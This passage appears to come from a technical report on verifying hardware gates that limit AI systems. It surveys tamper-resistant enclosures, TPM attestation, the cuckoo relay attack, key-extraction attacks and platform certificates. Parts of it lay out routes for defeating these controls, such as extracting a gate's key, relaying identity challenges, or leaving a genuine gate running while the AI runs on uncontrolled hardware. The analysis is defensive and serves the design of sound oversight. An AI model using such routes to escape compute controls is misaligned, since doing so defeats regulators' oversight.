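*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the enclosure of IBM's 4765 security module. A flexible plastic envelope covered in hard resin wraps the whole board. The envelope has four layers of mesh, with tracks no more than 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The mesh layout varies between devices, so an attacker who dissects one unit does not learn the layout of another.

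Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that they knew of no public report of a successful attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. Other researchers had used needles to get past the protection in two models of payment-card terminal. The lack of publicly reported attacks on HSMs is encouraging, but makers publish few details of their enclosures, so outsiders have little to examine.

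Chips may offer little resistance to someone who can open the device. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, a security notice about attacks through the back of some programmable chips, advises customers to assume that the chips don't protect against someone who has physical possession of them. It suggests tamper-evident or tamper-responding enclosures for higher-risk systems. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is now building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon.

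*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an enclosure that responds to an intrusion by disabling the accelerator, the chip that runs the AI model, rather than only erasing keys. An owner who opened the case to remove the gate would then lose the computing power the gate controlled.

#### The trouble with batteries

The enclosure protects the device in transit only if the maker switches on the monitoring at the factory and a battery keeps it running until the device reaches the buyer. Heat, cold and vibration are often worse during transport than in a server room, and they can set off the alarm. Immler and colleagues report that makers typically send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the enclosure stayed intact.

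Obermaier and Immler (2018) write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery supplies too little power for very sensitive measurements. A monitor that must run for years on a small battery therefore cannot detect intrusions as sensitively as one on mains power.

The enclosure responds to an intrusion by erasing the secrets inside, but a new HSM holds no operational keys yet. An intrusion therefore leaves useful evidence only if the maker has stored some other secret in the unit, and the buyer has to check that this secret is still there. If it is gone, the cause could be an attack, a flat battery or a freezing aircraft hold. The buyer can't easily tell which, so the unit should go back whatever the cause.

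### A cover that acts as the key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery because the device does not store its main key. Tiny manufacturing variations in the cover's mesh of electrodes give each cover its own pattern of capacitances, a measure of how much charge neighbouring electrodes can hold. Even the factory cannot reproduce such a feature on purpose, and engineers call it a physically unclonable function (PUF).

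When the device starts, it first checks for broken or short-circuited tracks. It then measures 128 differences in capacitance, converts them into a key and uses the key to decrypt its sensitive data. Drilling through the cover changes some of the capacitances, so the device can no longer derive the right key. The device can detect the damage when it next starts, even after months in a warehouse without power.

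The team measured 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A hole 0.3 mm wide is certain to damage at least 23 of the 128 values, which removes about 80 bits of the key, far too many to guess. In one test, such a hole changed 47 values. The team had to switch off the check for broken tracks to run these experiments. With the check on, an unrepaired hole would already have caused an alarm.

Repairing the cut tracks made the attack more promising. After drilling a 5 mm hole, the researchers reconnected the tracks with very thin copper wire, which left 18 values wrong, equivalent to about 62 bits. They had made the task easier by repairing the inner tracks before fitting the cover. With a repaired 0.3 mm hole in a carefully chosen place, only eight values stayed wrong, or about 28 bits by the same calculation. A computer could quickly search that many possibilities if the attacker managed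 to measure the rest of the cover through the hole. A separate measurement of the total capacitances still revealed both repairs.

Any such cover must also tolerate ordinary changes in its surroundings. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma", because a cover that tolerates heat and ageing may also fail to detect a careful attack. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 °C and 60 °C and found that the changes were small enough for the device to correct. These were laboratory covers without their final resin, and the experiments included only attempts to penetrate the top of the enclosure. An attacker can also work on such a device while it has no power and cannot respond.

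### Detecting tampering by radio

A mesh is difficult to extend around something as large as a server. Staat and colleagues instead placed two antennas inside a metal server case. One sends a radio signal, and the other receives it after it bounces around the interior. A monitor compares the received signal with a reference recorded when the server was known to be intact. Opening the lid, moving a cable or adding a chip changes how the signal travels.

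This system needs a battery because it has to monitor the case continuously. Its designers say that the owner must treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have tampered with the monitor while the power was off.

The researchers tested the system with a robot that pushed metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm at a depth of 16 mm. In a ten-day trial on a working server, the robot used needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm while the processors alternated between idling and full load. With the alarm set so that normal operation never triggered it, a professional measuring instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

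The 117 positions excluded a part of the server that the antennas barely covered, and an informed attacker would go in there. The trial also did not reproduce the temperatures, humidity and shocks of delivery. A maker who recorded the reference at the factory would have to set the alarm to tolerate these, and might then miss more intrusions.

Later tests showed that a moving part can make the alarm much less reliable. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, used a much narrower band of radio frequencies, because the original band was wide enough to cause regulatory problems. They set the alarm threshold on a desktop computer with one of its fans off. When they turned the fan on, 83% of checks on the untouched computer gave a false alarm. Raising the threshold to allow for the fan removed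 the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of needle insertions.

A panel of 64 small, adjustable reflectors inside the case improved detection by cancelling the effect of the fan. The system then missed 23% of insertions with no false alarms. The panel also helped against an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, learns how a needle changes the signal and transmits another signal to hide the change. If the panel's settings are secret and random, the attacker does not know what to transmit. At the most favourable frequencies, the system missed fewer than 10% of insertions under this attack. But neither version is reliable enough to be the only protection for a device that controls an AI system.

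### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers seldom test an enclosure themselves and usually rely on a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, including HSMs. The standard has four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) explains that Level 1 requires little more than production-grade components and Level 2 adds tamper evidence. Levels 3 and 4 require the device to respond to tampering.

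| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an intrusion and erasing keys | At removable covers and doors | Over the whole enclosure |
| Conditions outside the normal operating range | Built-in protection, or laboratory tests | Built-in protection |
| Faults that an attacker causes deliberately | No specific protection | Specific protection |
| Logging in | Each operator has an identity | Each operator also needs a second factor |

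atsec (2019), a security testing company, gives a similar summary. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* includes a longer comparison, based partly on a 2009 draft of the standard, which lists another difference that matters on delivery. Level 3 requires the maker to document its delivery procedures, while Level 4 also requires operators to authenticate themselves using information from the maker.

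A Level 3 device needs a strong enclosure, but its sensors may cover only the parts that open, so someone who cuts through a solid wall might not trigger them. A Level 4 device is built to detect such cuts, but this requires constant monitoring. That makes the battery a possible single point of failure, as ICANN noted when it chose a Level 3 device for the internet's root key.

Designs vary widely within a level. Immler and colleagues point out that HP's Atalla module held certificates at both Level 3 and Level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, and that the Level 4 version apparently differed only in erasing its keys outside a certain temperature range. The module's mesh had tracks 1 mm wide, much coarser than IBM's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted only four products at the top level in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and found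 little public information about how they resist tampering.

NIST moved FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "historical" list in September 2026. According to NIST, their documentation may no longer reflect current guidance, but the move does not revoke them.

#### Why the certificate does not cover the delivered unit

Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its module against the standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. The laboratory does not examine every unit the vendor later sells. A counterfeit could carry the certified model's name and number, and an attacker could add an implant to a genuine unit after it left the factory. The certificate would remain valid for the model in both cases.

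Some certificates also depend on what the buyer does. According to NIST's *Caveats*, a certificate may require the user to fit tamper-evident seals as described in the Security Policy, the document that sets out how to use the module. It may also require the user to install and configure the module according to a particular section of that policy. Without that configuration, NIST does not consider the module validated.

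The buyer can still use the certificate on delivery to check that the unit's hardware and firmware versions are the certified ones and that every seal is where the policy specifies. For a gating device, though, even a perfect match would leave the fifth claim untested, because FIPS 140-3 does not cover whether an AI system can run without the module's permission.

### Buying at random from ordinary stock

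Someone who wants to tamper with one buyer's device has to know which device that is. The buyer can make it harder to identify by buying from ordinary stock without revealing what the device is for, choosing the unit in person and carrying it away. If a warehouse holds 200 identical HSMs and an attacker has altered one, a buyer who picks at random has a 0.5% chance of getting it. To raise that chance to 50%, the attacker would have to alter 100.

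Dismantling some of the purchased units makes altering large numbers risky as well. Suppose the buyer takes six units at random from a large stock, dismantles five and uses the sixth. If the attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the stock, and dismantling always reveals the change, the attack succeeds unnoticed with probability *f*(1 − *f*)⁵. This probability is at most 6.7%, when one unit in six is altered. Altering more units raises the chance that the buyer uses an altered one, but also the chance that dismantling reveals the attack. This method requires the buyer to pay for five extra HSMs.

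Buying at random offers much less protection against an attacker who does not care which customer is affected. The implanted Ledger wallets came from an authorised reseller, so a buyer choosing a wallet there at random could still have bought an implanted one. Ordinary stock may also have passed through more hands than a direct shipment from the maker. Random choice offers no protection if every unit contains the same alteration.

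Anonymity also conflicts with some of the custody checks. Thales emails the customer the serial numbers and transport strings before shipping, so its staff and anyone who reads the email know which HSM is going where. A buyer could have both protections only if the maker released the strings after the buyer had chosen a unit.

A buyer of AI hardware can more easily keep a unit's destination from the supplier when many units exist. Petrie's security blocks would be part of mass-produced AI chips, so a buyer could choose from thousands. A purpose-built gate made in a batch of ten would not be available from ordinary stock, and its supplier would probably know where every unit was going.

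## Proving identity with a key installed at manufacture

A private key inside a chip is much harder to copy than a serial number on a case, because the chip can use the key without revealing it. A maker can therefore install a private key in each unit at the factory and sign a certificate for the matching public key. A buyer can later challenge the device to check whether it holds the key that the maker certified. A correct answer supports the first claim, that the device is the right unit, but only for the chip that answers, so a device that has been altered elsewhere can still pass, as the implanted Ledger wallets did.

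### The TPM's endorsement key

Each TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair that identifies that individual chip. According to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019), a guide from an open-source project, the TPM's maker usually creates the key at the factory. The maker also issues a certificate containing the public key, the maker's name and the chip's model and version. The verifier checks this certificate against the maker's root certificate, which it already trusts. The TPM derives the endorsement key from a secret seed and a fixed template. The same seed and template always produce the same key, so anyone who copied the seed could produce the key too.

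Most endorsement keys can decrypt messages but cannot sign them. One reason is privacy, since services could track a computer that signed everything with one permanent key. The TPM instead signs its reports with an attestation key that it generates itself. The verifier needs evidence that this attestation key is inside the TPM that the maker certified.

A device can prove its identity with a key installed at manufacture through an exchange called credential activation. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, sets out the usual four steps. Each step before the new certificate is issued rules out a different kind of impostor.

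1. The computer sends the verifier its endorsement certificate and the public half of the attestation key. The verifier checks the certificate, which excludes a fake TPM whose key no maker has certified.
2. The verifier generates a random secret, encrypts it to the endorsement key and names the attestation key in the message. An impostor who has only copied a genuine certificate cannot decrypt this, and a recorded answer to an earlier challenge contains the wrong secret.
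3. The TPM decrypts the message, checks that it holds the named attestation key and releases the secret, which the computer sends back. This excludes a computer that has a genuine TPM but offers an attestation key kept in ordinary software, where an attacker could use it to sign any report.
4. The verifier compares the returned secret with the original. If they match, it issues a certificate for the attestation key, which the TPM can then use to sign reports.

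The name in step 2 is a hash of the attestation key's public half and its settings. The verifier encrypts a random seed to the endorsement key, derives another key from the seed and the name, and encrypts the secret with that key. Recovering the secret therefore requires both the endorsement key and the right name. tpm.dev's *TPM2_ActivateCredential()* (2021), a tutorial on the command that performs step 3, explains that the command fails if the caller has no access to the named key. The verifier must also check that the settings restrict the attestation key to signing reports that the TPM itself produced. Otherwise, software on the computer could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

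The link between the two keys remains useful after commissioning. If the endorsement key turns out to be compromised, the link lets whoever certified the attestation key revoke that key, as *How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023) points out.

So far the verifier knows only that it has reached some genuine TPM. To identify a particular unit, the buyer needs the expected endorsement key from the maker, sent separately from the goods. If the maker emails this public key, it is useless to someone who can only read the email, unlike the strings that unlock a Luna HSM. An attacker who can change the email could still substitute another key.

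The exchange also has a privacy mode, in which the computer sends genuine certificates for several TPMs and the verifier encrypts the same secret to each of them. The verifier then learns that one of those TPMs answered, but not which one. A buyer checking a specific device should refuse this mode.

#### Two flaws disclosed in 2026

In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in the reference code it gives TPM makers. Its *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes a flaw that could make a TPM confirm an attestation key it did not hold, which defeats step 3. The group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that affects endorsement keys that use RSA, a public-key method. An attacker could recover the verifier's secret by sending the TPM many messages and timing each decryption.

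Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM's commands. That keeps out most outsiders, but not a company that runs an AI system on its own computers.

CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), last revised on 12 August, lists 37 organisations. AMD and Intel were affected, four others were not, and the status of the remaining 31, including the chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics, was unknown.

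Verifiers can protect themselves without waiting for every TPM to be updated. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends replacing the secret in step 2 with a temporary key. The TPM uses that key to authenticate a statement that names the attestation key and gives its own firmware version. This deals with the first flaw, provided the verifier makes one additional check on the statement.

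The timing attack would still work if the verifier encrypted the temporary key to an RSA endorsement key. The guidance therefore recommends moving to elliptic-curve keys, another kind of public key. Verifiers that must keep RSA can set a deadline instead. The attack needs about one decryption for each bit it recovers, so if a TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a 100-second deadline limits the attacker to about 1,000 of the 2,048 bits needed.

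### Factory identities in HSMs and DICE

HSMs often have factory identities too, usually with a key that can sign. Yubico's YubiHSM 2, for example, comes with a signing key and a certificate that leads back to Yubico. The HSM can generate a new key and use the factory key to sign a statement that the new key originated inside it. The buyer then has the HSM sign a fresh random number with the new key. The Marvell HSMs in Google's cloud have two certificate chains, one from Marvell and one from Google, so an attacker would have to forge certificates from both companies.

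A TPM's certificate identifies only one chip in a computer. An HSM's certificate can cover more if the maker installs the identity key after closing the enclosure and the enclosure erases that key when it detects an intrusion. If the HSM can then prove it holds the key, that is also evidence that nobody has triggered the intrusion sensors. Not every HSM works this way, so the buyer has to ask what happens to the factory key after an alarm.

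The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) ties a device's identity to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group developed it to give small devices a unique identity with very little hardware. The factory gives each chip a random number called the unique device secret, which the chip's start-up circuitry can read only in the first moments after power-on. The chip then works through its firmware in layers:

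- The start-up circuitry hashes the first layer of firmware and combines the hash with the unique secret: *S*₁ = H(unique secret, H(layer 1)). It passes *S*₁ to the first layer and blocks access to the unique secret until the next restart.
- The first layer generates its identity key from *S*₁. If someone has changed the first layer, *S*₁ is different, so the key is different and the maker's certificate does not match it.
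- The first layer hashes the second and derives *S*₂ = H(*S*₁, H(layer 2)) for it. It also signs a certificate that contains the second layer's key and hash, and later layers can repeat the process.

A TPM's ordinary endorsement key stays the same whatever firmware the computer runs, whereas a DICE identity also provides some evidence for the second claim, that the firmware is the approved version. But a legitimate update to the first layer changes the device's identity, so the maker has to certify the new key. Designers therefore keep that layer small and try not to change it. Some newer TPMs apply the same principle to their own firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group, they can have an additional endorsement key that changes with each firmware update, and the TPM's own start-up code certifies the replacement.

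DICE hashes code before it runs, so it cannot detect an attack that changes the code in memory afterwards. It also cannot detect an extra chip on the circuit board. Anyone who copied the device's unique secret at the factory could calculate the keys for the approved firmware while running different firmware.

### The cuckoo attack

A device can pass an identity check by relaying another device's answers. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a “cuckoo attack”, in which malware on a user's computer forwards each challenge to a genuine TPM in a machine that the attacker controls. That TPM answers correctly and reports approved software, so the user concludes that their own computer is safe and types in a password, which the malware steals.

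Parno used formal logic to find the faulty assumption. Suppose Alice knows that nobody has physically tampered with her computer, *C*. Malware on *C* reports that it contains a certain TPM, *M*, which is really in the attacker's machine. Without other evidence, Alice relies on this rule:

*C* reports that *M* is inside it → *M* is inside *C*

She concludes from the rule that *M* is in a physically secure computer and deserves trust. But *M* is in an insecure computer, so it does not deserve trust. The contradiction comes from letting a possibly infected computer identify its own TPM.

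#### Cutting the connection or timing the answer

Disconnecting the computer from every network stops the forwarding, but Parno shows that it does not stop the attack. An attacker with physical possession of *M* may be able to extract its private key and give the malware that key, the certificate and a list of approved measurements. The malware can then imitate *M* without a connection.

Measuring the response time did not look like a promising way to detect forwarding either. TPMs at the time took half a second or more to produce a signature, and that time varied so much that it would hide the few milliseconds added by forwarding.

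In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) tried to overcome this by timing 200 requests as a group. They considered a harder version of the attack, in which the user already knows the right TPM's key. The attacker hides the genuine computer elsewhere, puts an impostor in its place and forwards the challenges to the genuine one. In the proposed defence, a smart card sends the requests and compares their total time with earlier measurements from the untampered computer.

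In tests with a Dell computer and an STMicroelectronics TPM, normal timing variation would have hidden a total delay of up to 0.82 milliseconds. The messages totaled about 1.5 megabytes, so an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to forward them undetected. The researchers concluded that such a link required a cable, which someone inspecting a public terminal would notice.

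This protection is weak in a data centre, where faster links are common and an extra cable goes unnoticed. A delay of 0.82 milliseconds over 200 exchanges is about 4 microseconds per exchange, enough for a signal to travel roughly 400 metres through optical fibre and back. The genuine machine could therefore be in another building if the forwarding equipment added no delay.

The experiment also left the test's reliability uncertain. The researchers timed the TPM and the smart cards separately and never tested the complete system. They calculated the threshold from the largest cluster of timings, but the TPM's clusters were 4 milliseconds apart and the smart cards' were 0.6 seconds apart. They acknowledged that false alarms were likely.

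#### Reaching the right TPM

Parno preferred a dedicated socket that connects the verifier's equipment directly to the TPM, bypassing any malware, but thought computer makers were unlikely to add one. The more practical alternative was for the manufacturer to derive a short code from the TPM's public key and print it on the case. Someone with access to the case could replace the label, so the buyer should get the code from the manufacturer through a separate channel.

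These measures are easier to combine at commissioning than at a public terminal. The buyer can obtain the expected public key in advance, connect the device to their own equipment by a short cable and test it in a room that blocks radio signals. Knowing the key lets the buyer reject any other genuine TPM, and the isolation prevents the device from forwarding the test to a TPM elsewhere. An impostor would then need to contain a copy of the right private key or the right TPM itself.

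Someone could remove the TPM from the approved circuit board and solder it to an altered one, and credential activation would still succeed. To address this problem, the Trusted Computing Group relies on platform certificates, which tie a TPM to a particular computer.

Isolation also ends when the device goes into service. An operator could leave the genuine gate running in a cupboard, where it answers every identity challenge, while the AI system runs on hardware that the gate does not control. Fink and colleagues describe earlier proposals to follow an identity check with an encrypted session that only the genuine device can open. Such a session stops an impostor from reading or changing the messages, but it does not show that the genuine device controls the AI system.

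### When someone else has the key

A copied key undermines even an isolated test, because a device holding the copy gives the same answers as the original. An attacker might calculate the private key from the public one, extract it from the original device or get it from the maker.

#### Predictable keys from a certified chip

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes has the private key, so they must be unpredictable. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues found that a software library in Infineon's security chips chose primes with a particular structure:

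*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known number, the product of the first several primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 bits and *M* has 971, which leaves only about 53 bits for *k*. The researchers reduced the search for *a* to about 2³⁴ possibilities and, for each one, used an existing algorithm to calculate the rest of the prime.

"The Return of Coppersmith's Attack" estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key with the ROCA flaw would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or about 51 days on 1,000 cores. Renting the computers would have cost $20,000 to $40,000, or $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key. The flaw affected smart cards, TPMs and security keys, including some that were security-certified. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

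A device with such a key could pass credential activation, and so could an impostor who had worked out the private key. A free program can detect the structure from the public key in a fraction of a second. A buyer can run this test on a device's identity key and on the maker's certificate keys, but it detects only this flaw. A dishonest maker could choose keys from a secret list, much as the counterfeit Trezor chose recovery phrases, and each public key would look normal.

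#### Extracting a key from a TPM

Many computers have a firmware TPM, which runs inside the main processor instead of on a separate chip. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered signing keys by measuring small differences in how long TPMs took to sign messages. They recovered an elliptic-curve key from Intel's firmware TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, and also recovered keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM on a separate chip. An attacker who obtained an attestation key this way could sign false reports without knowing the endorsement key. Both companies issued updates.

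In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues briefly disturbed the voltage of AMD processors to extract a secret unique to each chip, then used it to decrypt everything the firmware TPM had stored. The attack took two to three hours of physical access and about $200 of equipment. From the decrypted data, an attacker could in principle recreate the endorsement key in ordinary software.

Attackers can also extract secrets from separate chips. In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky reported doing this to an Infineon chip used in TPMs, after months of work with acid and tiny needles.

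The difference in effort matters for a gating device because a courier might have a few hours with a parcel but would struggle to complete months of laboratory work unnoticed. An operator that wants to escape a limit has as long as it likes, and could extract the key after commissioning, disconnect the gate and let software answer the regulator's challenges. A firmware TPM of a kind that researchers have already broken is therefore a poor choice as the only proof of identity.

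#### A maker that keeps copies or certifies a false unit

A maker that uses key injection can keep copies of the keys, and a thief can steal those copies. RSA Security, the maker of SecurID login tokens, kept records of the secrets in its customers' tokens. In 2011 intruders stole information about SecurID from RSA. The company later confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace tokens.

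An endorsement certificate can include a statement about where the key came from. The documentation for trustedjava, a software library for TPMs, describes an optional field for the conditions under which the maker generated the key. A buyer can reject a TPM whose certificate states that the key came from outside the chip. But the statement comes from the maker, and the buyer cannot test whether a copy of the key exists.

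A maker could also issue a certificate to a device that should not get one. An employee might do this for a bribe, a government might order it, or an intruder might take over the system that issues certificates. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false website certificates, including one for Google that attackers used to spy on people in Iran. Web browsers accepted the certificates because their signatures were valid.

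Buyers can limit this risk by requiring makers to publish every certificate they issue, which would expose any unexplained extra certificates, or by requiring a second signature from an independent inspector. Neither measure would help if the approved design were malicious. Crypto AG could have given every rigged machine a unique key and a valid certificate, and each machine would have correctly proved that Crypto AG made it.

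### How long an identity key has to last

An identity key that is checked only once, at commissioning, has to resist attack only until that day. If a regulator wants to keep identifying the gate afterward, the key has to resist attack for as long as the gate is in service. SEALSQ's product page *QVault TPM* advertises a TPM for devices that stay in service for more than ten years. The maker's root key must resist attack for at least as long as the identity key, and it is a more valuable target because whoever breaks it can certify any number of fakes.

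The record for the largest RSA challenge number factored was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu had factored the 862-bit RSA-260. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to GPUs. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

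These records do not threaten a properly generated 2,048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that factoring one by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896 and would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. A better method could change that, and by late November there were rumours that an AI laboratory had discovered one, but America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026) found no published method or demonstration.

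A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve keys. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of such a computer, could break RSA-2048. It also notes that NIST plans to deprecate RSA-2048 in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. A gate commissioned in 2026 with a ten-year life would still be in use after both dates. The Trusted Computing Group advises replacing RSA endorsement keys with elliptic-curve ones because of the timing flaw, but this would not protect against a quantum computer.

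The replacements carry their own risks because they are newer. SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, had survived more than four years of public review as a candidate for a US standard. In 2022, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* described an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, withdrew it in 2026. A maker that had built either scheme permanently into a chip could not have fixed the chip with an update.

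HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two quantum-resistant methods that TPM makers are adopting, also rely on lattices but use different lattice problems. *Is RSA broken?* reports that CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, has published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. A buyer should read that assessment before choosing a device whose cryptographic methods cannot be changed.

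#### Post-quantum TPMs

Version 185 of the TPM standard added post-quantum support in March 2026, with ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). In credential activation, the verifier would use ML-KEM to protect the secret, and the TPM would sign its later reports with ML-DSA.

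Post-quantum TPMs are only starting to appear. *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an Infineon TPM signed with ML-DSA on the chip. The ML-KEM part ran on the host computer, so it did not test a post-quantum endorsement key. SEALSQ planned to supply samples of its post-quantum TPM in November 2026, but the endorsement certificates it lists still use RSA and elliptic curves. A buyer who wants a quantum-resistant identity has to check the endorsement certificate and every signature above it in the chain, not only the algorithms the chip supports.

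The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it already meets the group's new requirements and "PQC-upgradable" if it can meet them after a secure update. In August 2026 the group did not yet have a programme to certify either kind. The update process itself must resist quantum attacks, or an attacker could use it to install false firmware. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) announced a TPM that addresses part of this problem by protecting its firmware updates with quantum-resistant signatures.

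An upgraded TPM also needs someone to certify its new endorsement key. For the move from RSA to elliptic curves, the Trusted Computing Group suggests using the old key once to confirm the new one, preferably in a trusted environment. It compares this with the coming move to ML-KEM. An attacker who already has the old private key can get their own new key confirmed instead. The safest time to make the change is therefore at commissioning, while the buyer has the device isolated and can record the new key directly.

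## Checking parts and firmware against signed records

A genuine TPM will pass its identity check even if someone has soldered it into an altered computer. To test the second claim, that the parts and firmware are the approved ones, a buyer needs the maker's signed record of what left the factory and a way to compare it with what arrived.

### The maker's signed list of parts

A platform certificate is a list of a computer's components that the computer's maker signs and ties to its TPM. Diamond and colleagues built a demonstration around these certificates, using laptops and servers from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Intel, and hard drives from Seagate. One HP laptop's certificate listed HP as the signer, identified the endorsement certificate of the laptop's Infineon TPM, and gave the type, manufacturer and model of components such as the chassis. Platform certificates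 can also record serial numbers.

A certificate of this kind has no key of its own, so the TPM has to prove its identity before anyone can rely on the list. An attacker who copies the certificate onto another computer will fail that check because the computer has a different TPM. If the attacker moves the original TPM to another circuit board, the board's serial number should not match the one on the list.

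Dell and HP stored the certificate on the laptop itself. Changing the list would invalidate the signature, but an attacker could delete the certificate, so a buyer should reject a computer that arrives without a certificate the maker promised. With Intel's system, the buyer downloads the certificate from a website instead. In both cases the buyer has to obtain the maker's root certificate separately from the computer and trust the maker to describe the computer truthfully. Dell's factory signs its laptops' certificates with an HSM, so anyone who controlled that HSM could certify an altered laptop.

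### Testing a computer on arrival

In the demonstration's acceptance test, an administrator receives a computer through a channel that nobody can verify, such as a shop. The administrator starts it over the network with a separate test operating system. For the Dell and HP laptops, the test used HIRS, a prototype from the NSA:

1. A program on the laptop reads the TPM's endorsement certificate and makes an inventory of the hardware and firmware.
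2. It sends both to a server, which checks the signatures on the endorsement and platform certificates.
3. The server compares the manufacturer, model and serial number of each component with the maker's list.
4. If everything matches, the server issues a certificate for an attestation key in the TPM.

The NSA describes HIRS as a proof of concept and does not intend it for production use. Other equipment in the demonstration came with its maker's own tools.

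| Equipment | Tool | What the tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops and a server using Intel's system | AutoVerifyTool and TSCVerifyUtil | Parts against the factory's record, and the serial number of the TPM's certificate |
| Dell server | Secured Component Verification | Possession of a factory key, then parts |
| HPE server | Platform Certificate Verification Tool | Factory identity certificates and parts |
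| Seagate drives | TSCVerifyUtil with Seagate's software | Possession of a factory key, then firmware hashes |

These checks differ in strength. Dell's tool challenges the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board, to prove that it holds the private key certified at the factory. If the controller fails this test, the tool stops before it checks any parts. The tool works without a network connection, so a buyer can run it in an isolated room. Intel's tool checks that the serial number of the TPM's certificate matches the one listed in the platform certificate. Anyone can copy a serial number, so a buyer using this tool should also run credential activation.

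When challenged, the Seagate drives prove their identity by signing a timestamp and report their firmware by signing a message that includes 16 random bytes. The random bytes are safer than a timestamp, because an attacker who once had access to a genuine drive might have collected its signatures on future timestamps.

Dell's tool reports a mismatch if someone has swapped or removed a listed component, and logs what the factory installed and what is there now. Diamond and colleagues found that adding a central monitoring system improved their ability to detect unauthorised component swaps and firmware changes. However, they say their analysis was not a comprehensive test or a red-team exercise, in which skilled people play the attacker. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the tools can detect an ordinary swap, but not that they can detect a concealed one.

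### Later checks and authorised repairs

The same tools can run after the computer goes into service. In the demonstration, Microsoft's management software ran Intel's tool and a Windows version of HIRS on the laptops, and a mismatch returned an error for an administrator to investigate. HP's laptops could also record that someone had removed the cover.

Software from the security company Eclypsium compared each computer's firmware with a baseline recorded during the first scan. This comparison shows only what has changed since that scan. If someone had altered the firmware before delivery, the baseline would include the alteration.

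Legitimate repairs also cause mismatches. To record one, whoever is responsible for the change can issue a delta platform certificate, which refers to the original certificate and lists the parts added, removed or modified. Suppose a technician replaces memory module A with module B. The delta certificate records that A has gone and B has arrived, and the verifier works out the current list:

approved parts now = original parts − removed parts + added parts

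The maker does not have to sign the delta certificate, so the verifier must decide whose signatures to accept. An operator that signed its own certificates could approve any part, including one that disabled a gate. Diamond and colleagues mention creating a delta certificate as a possible response to a failed check, but an administrator who does this routinely may approve an attacker's part. For a gating device, it would be safer to have someone independent of the operator sign the delta certificate before the repair.

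### Silent implants and false serial numbers

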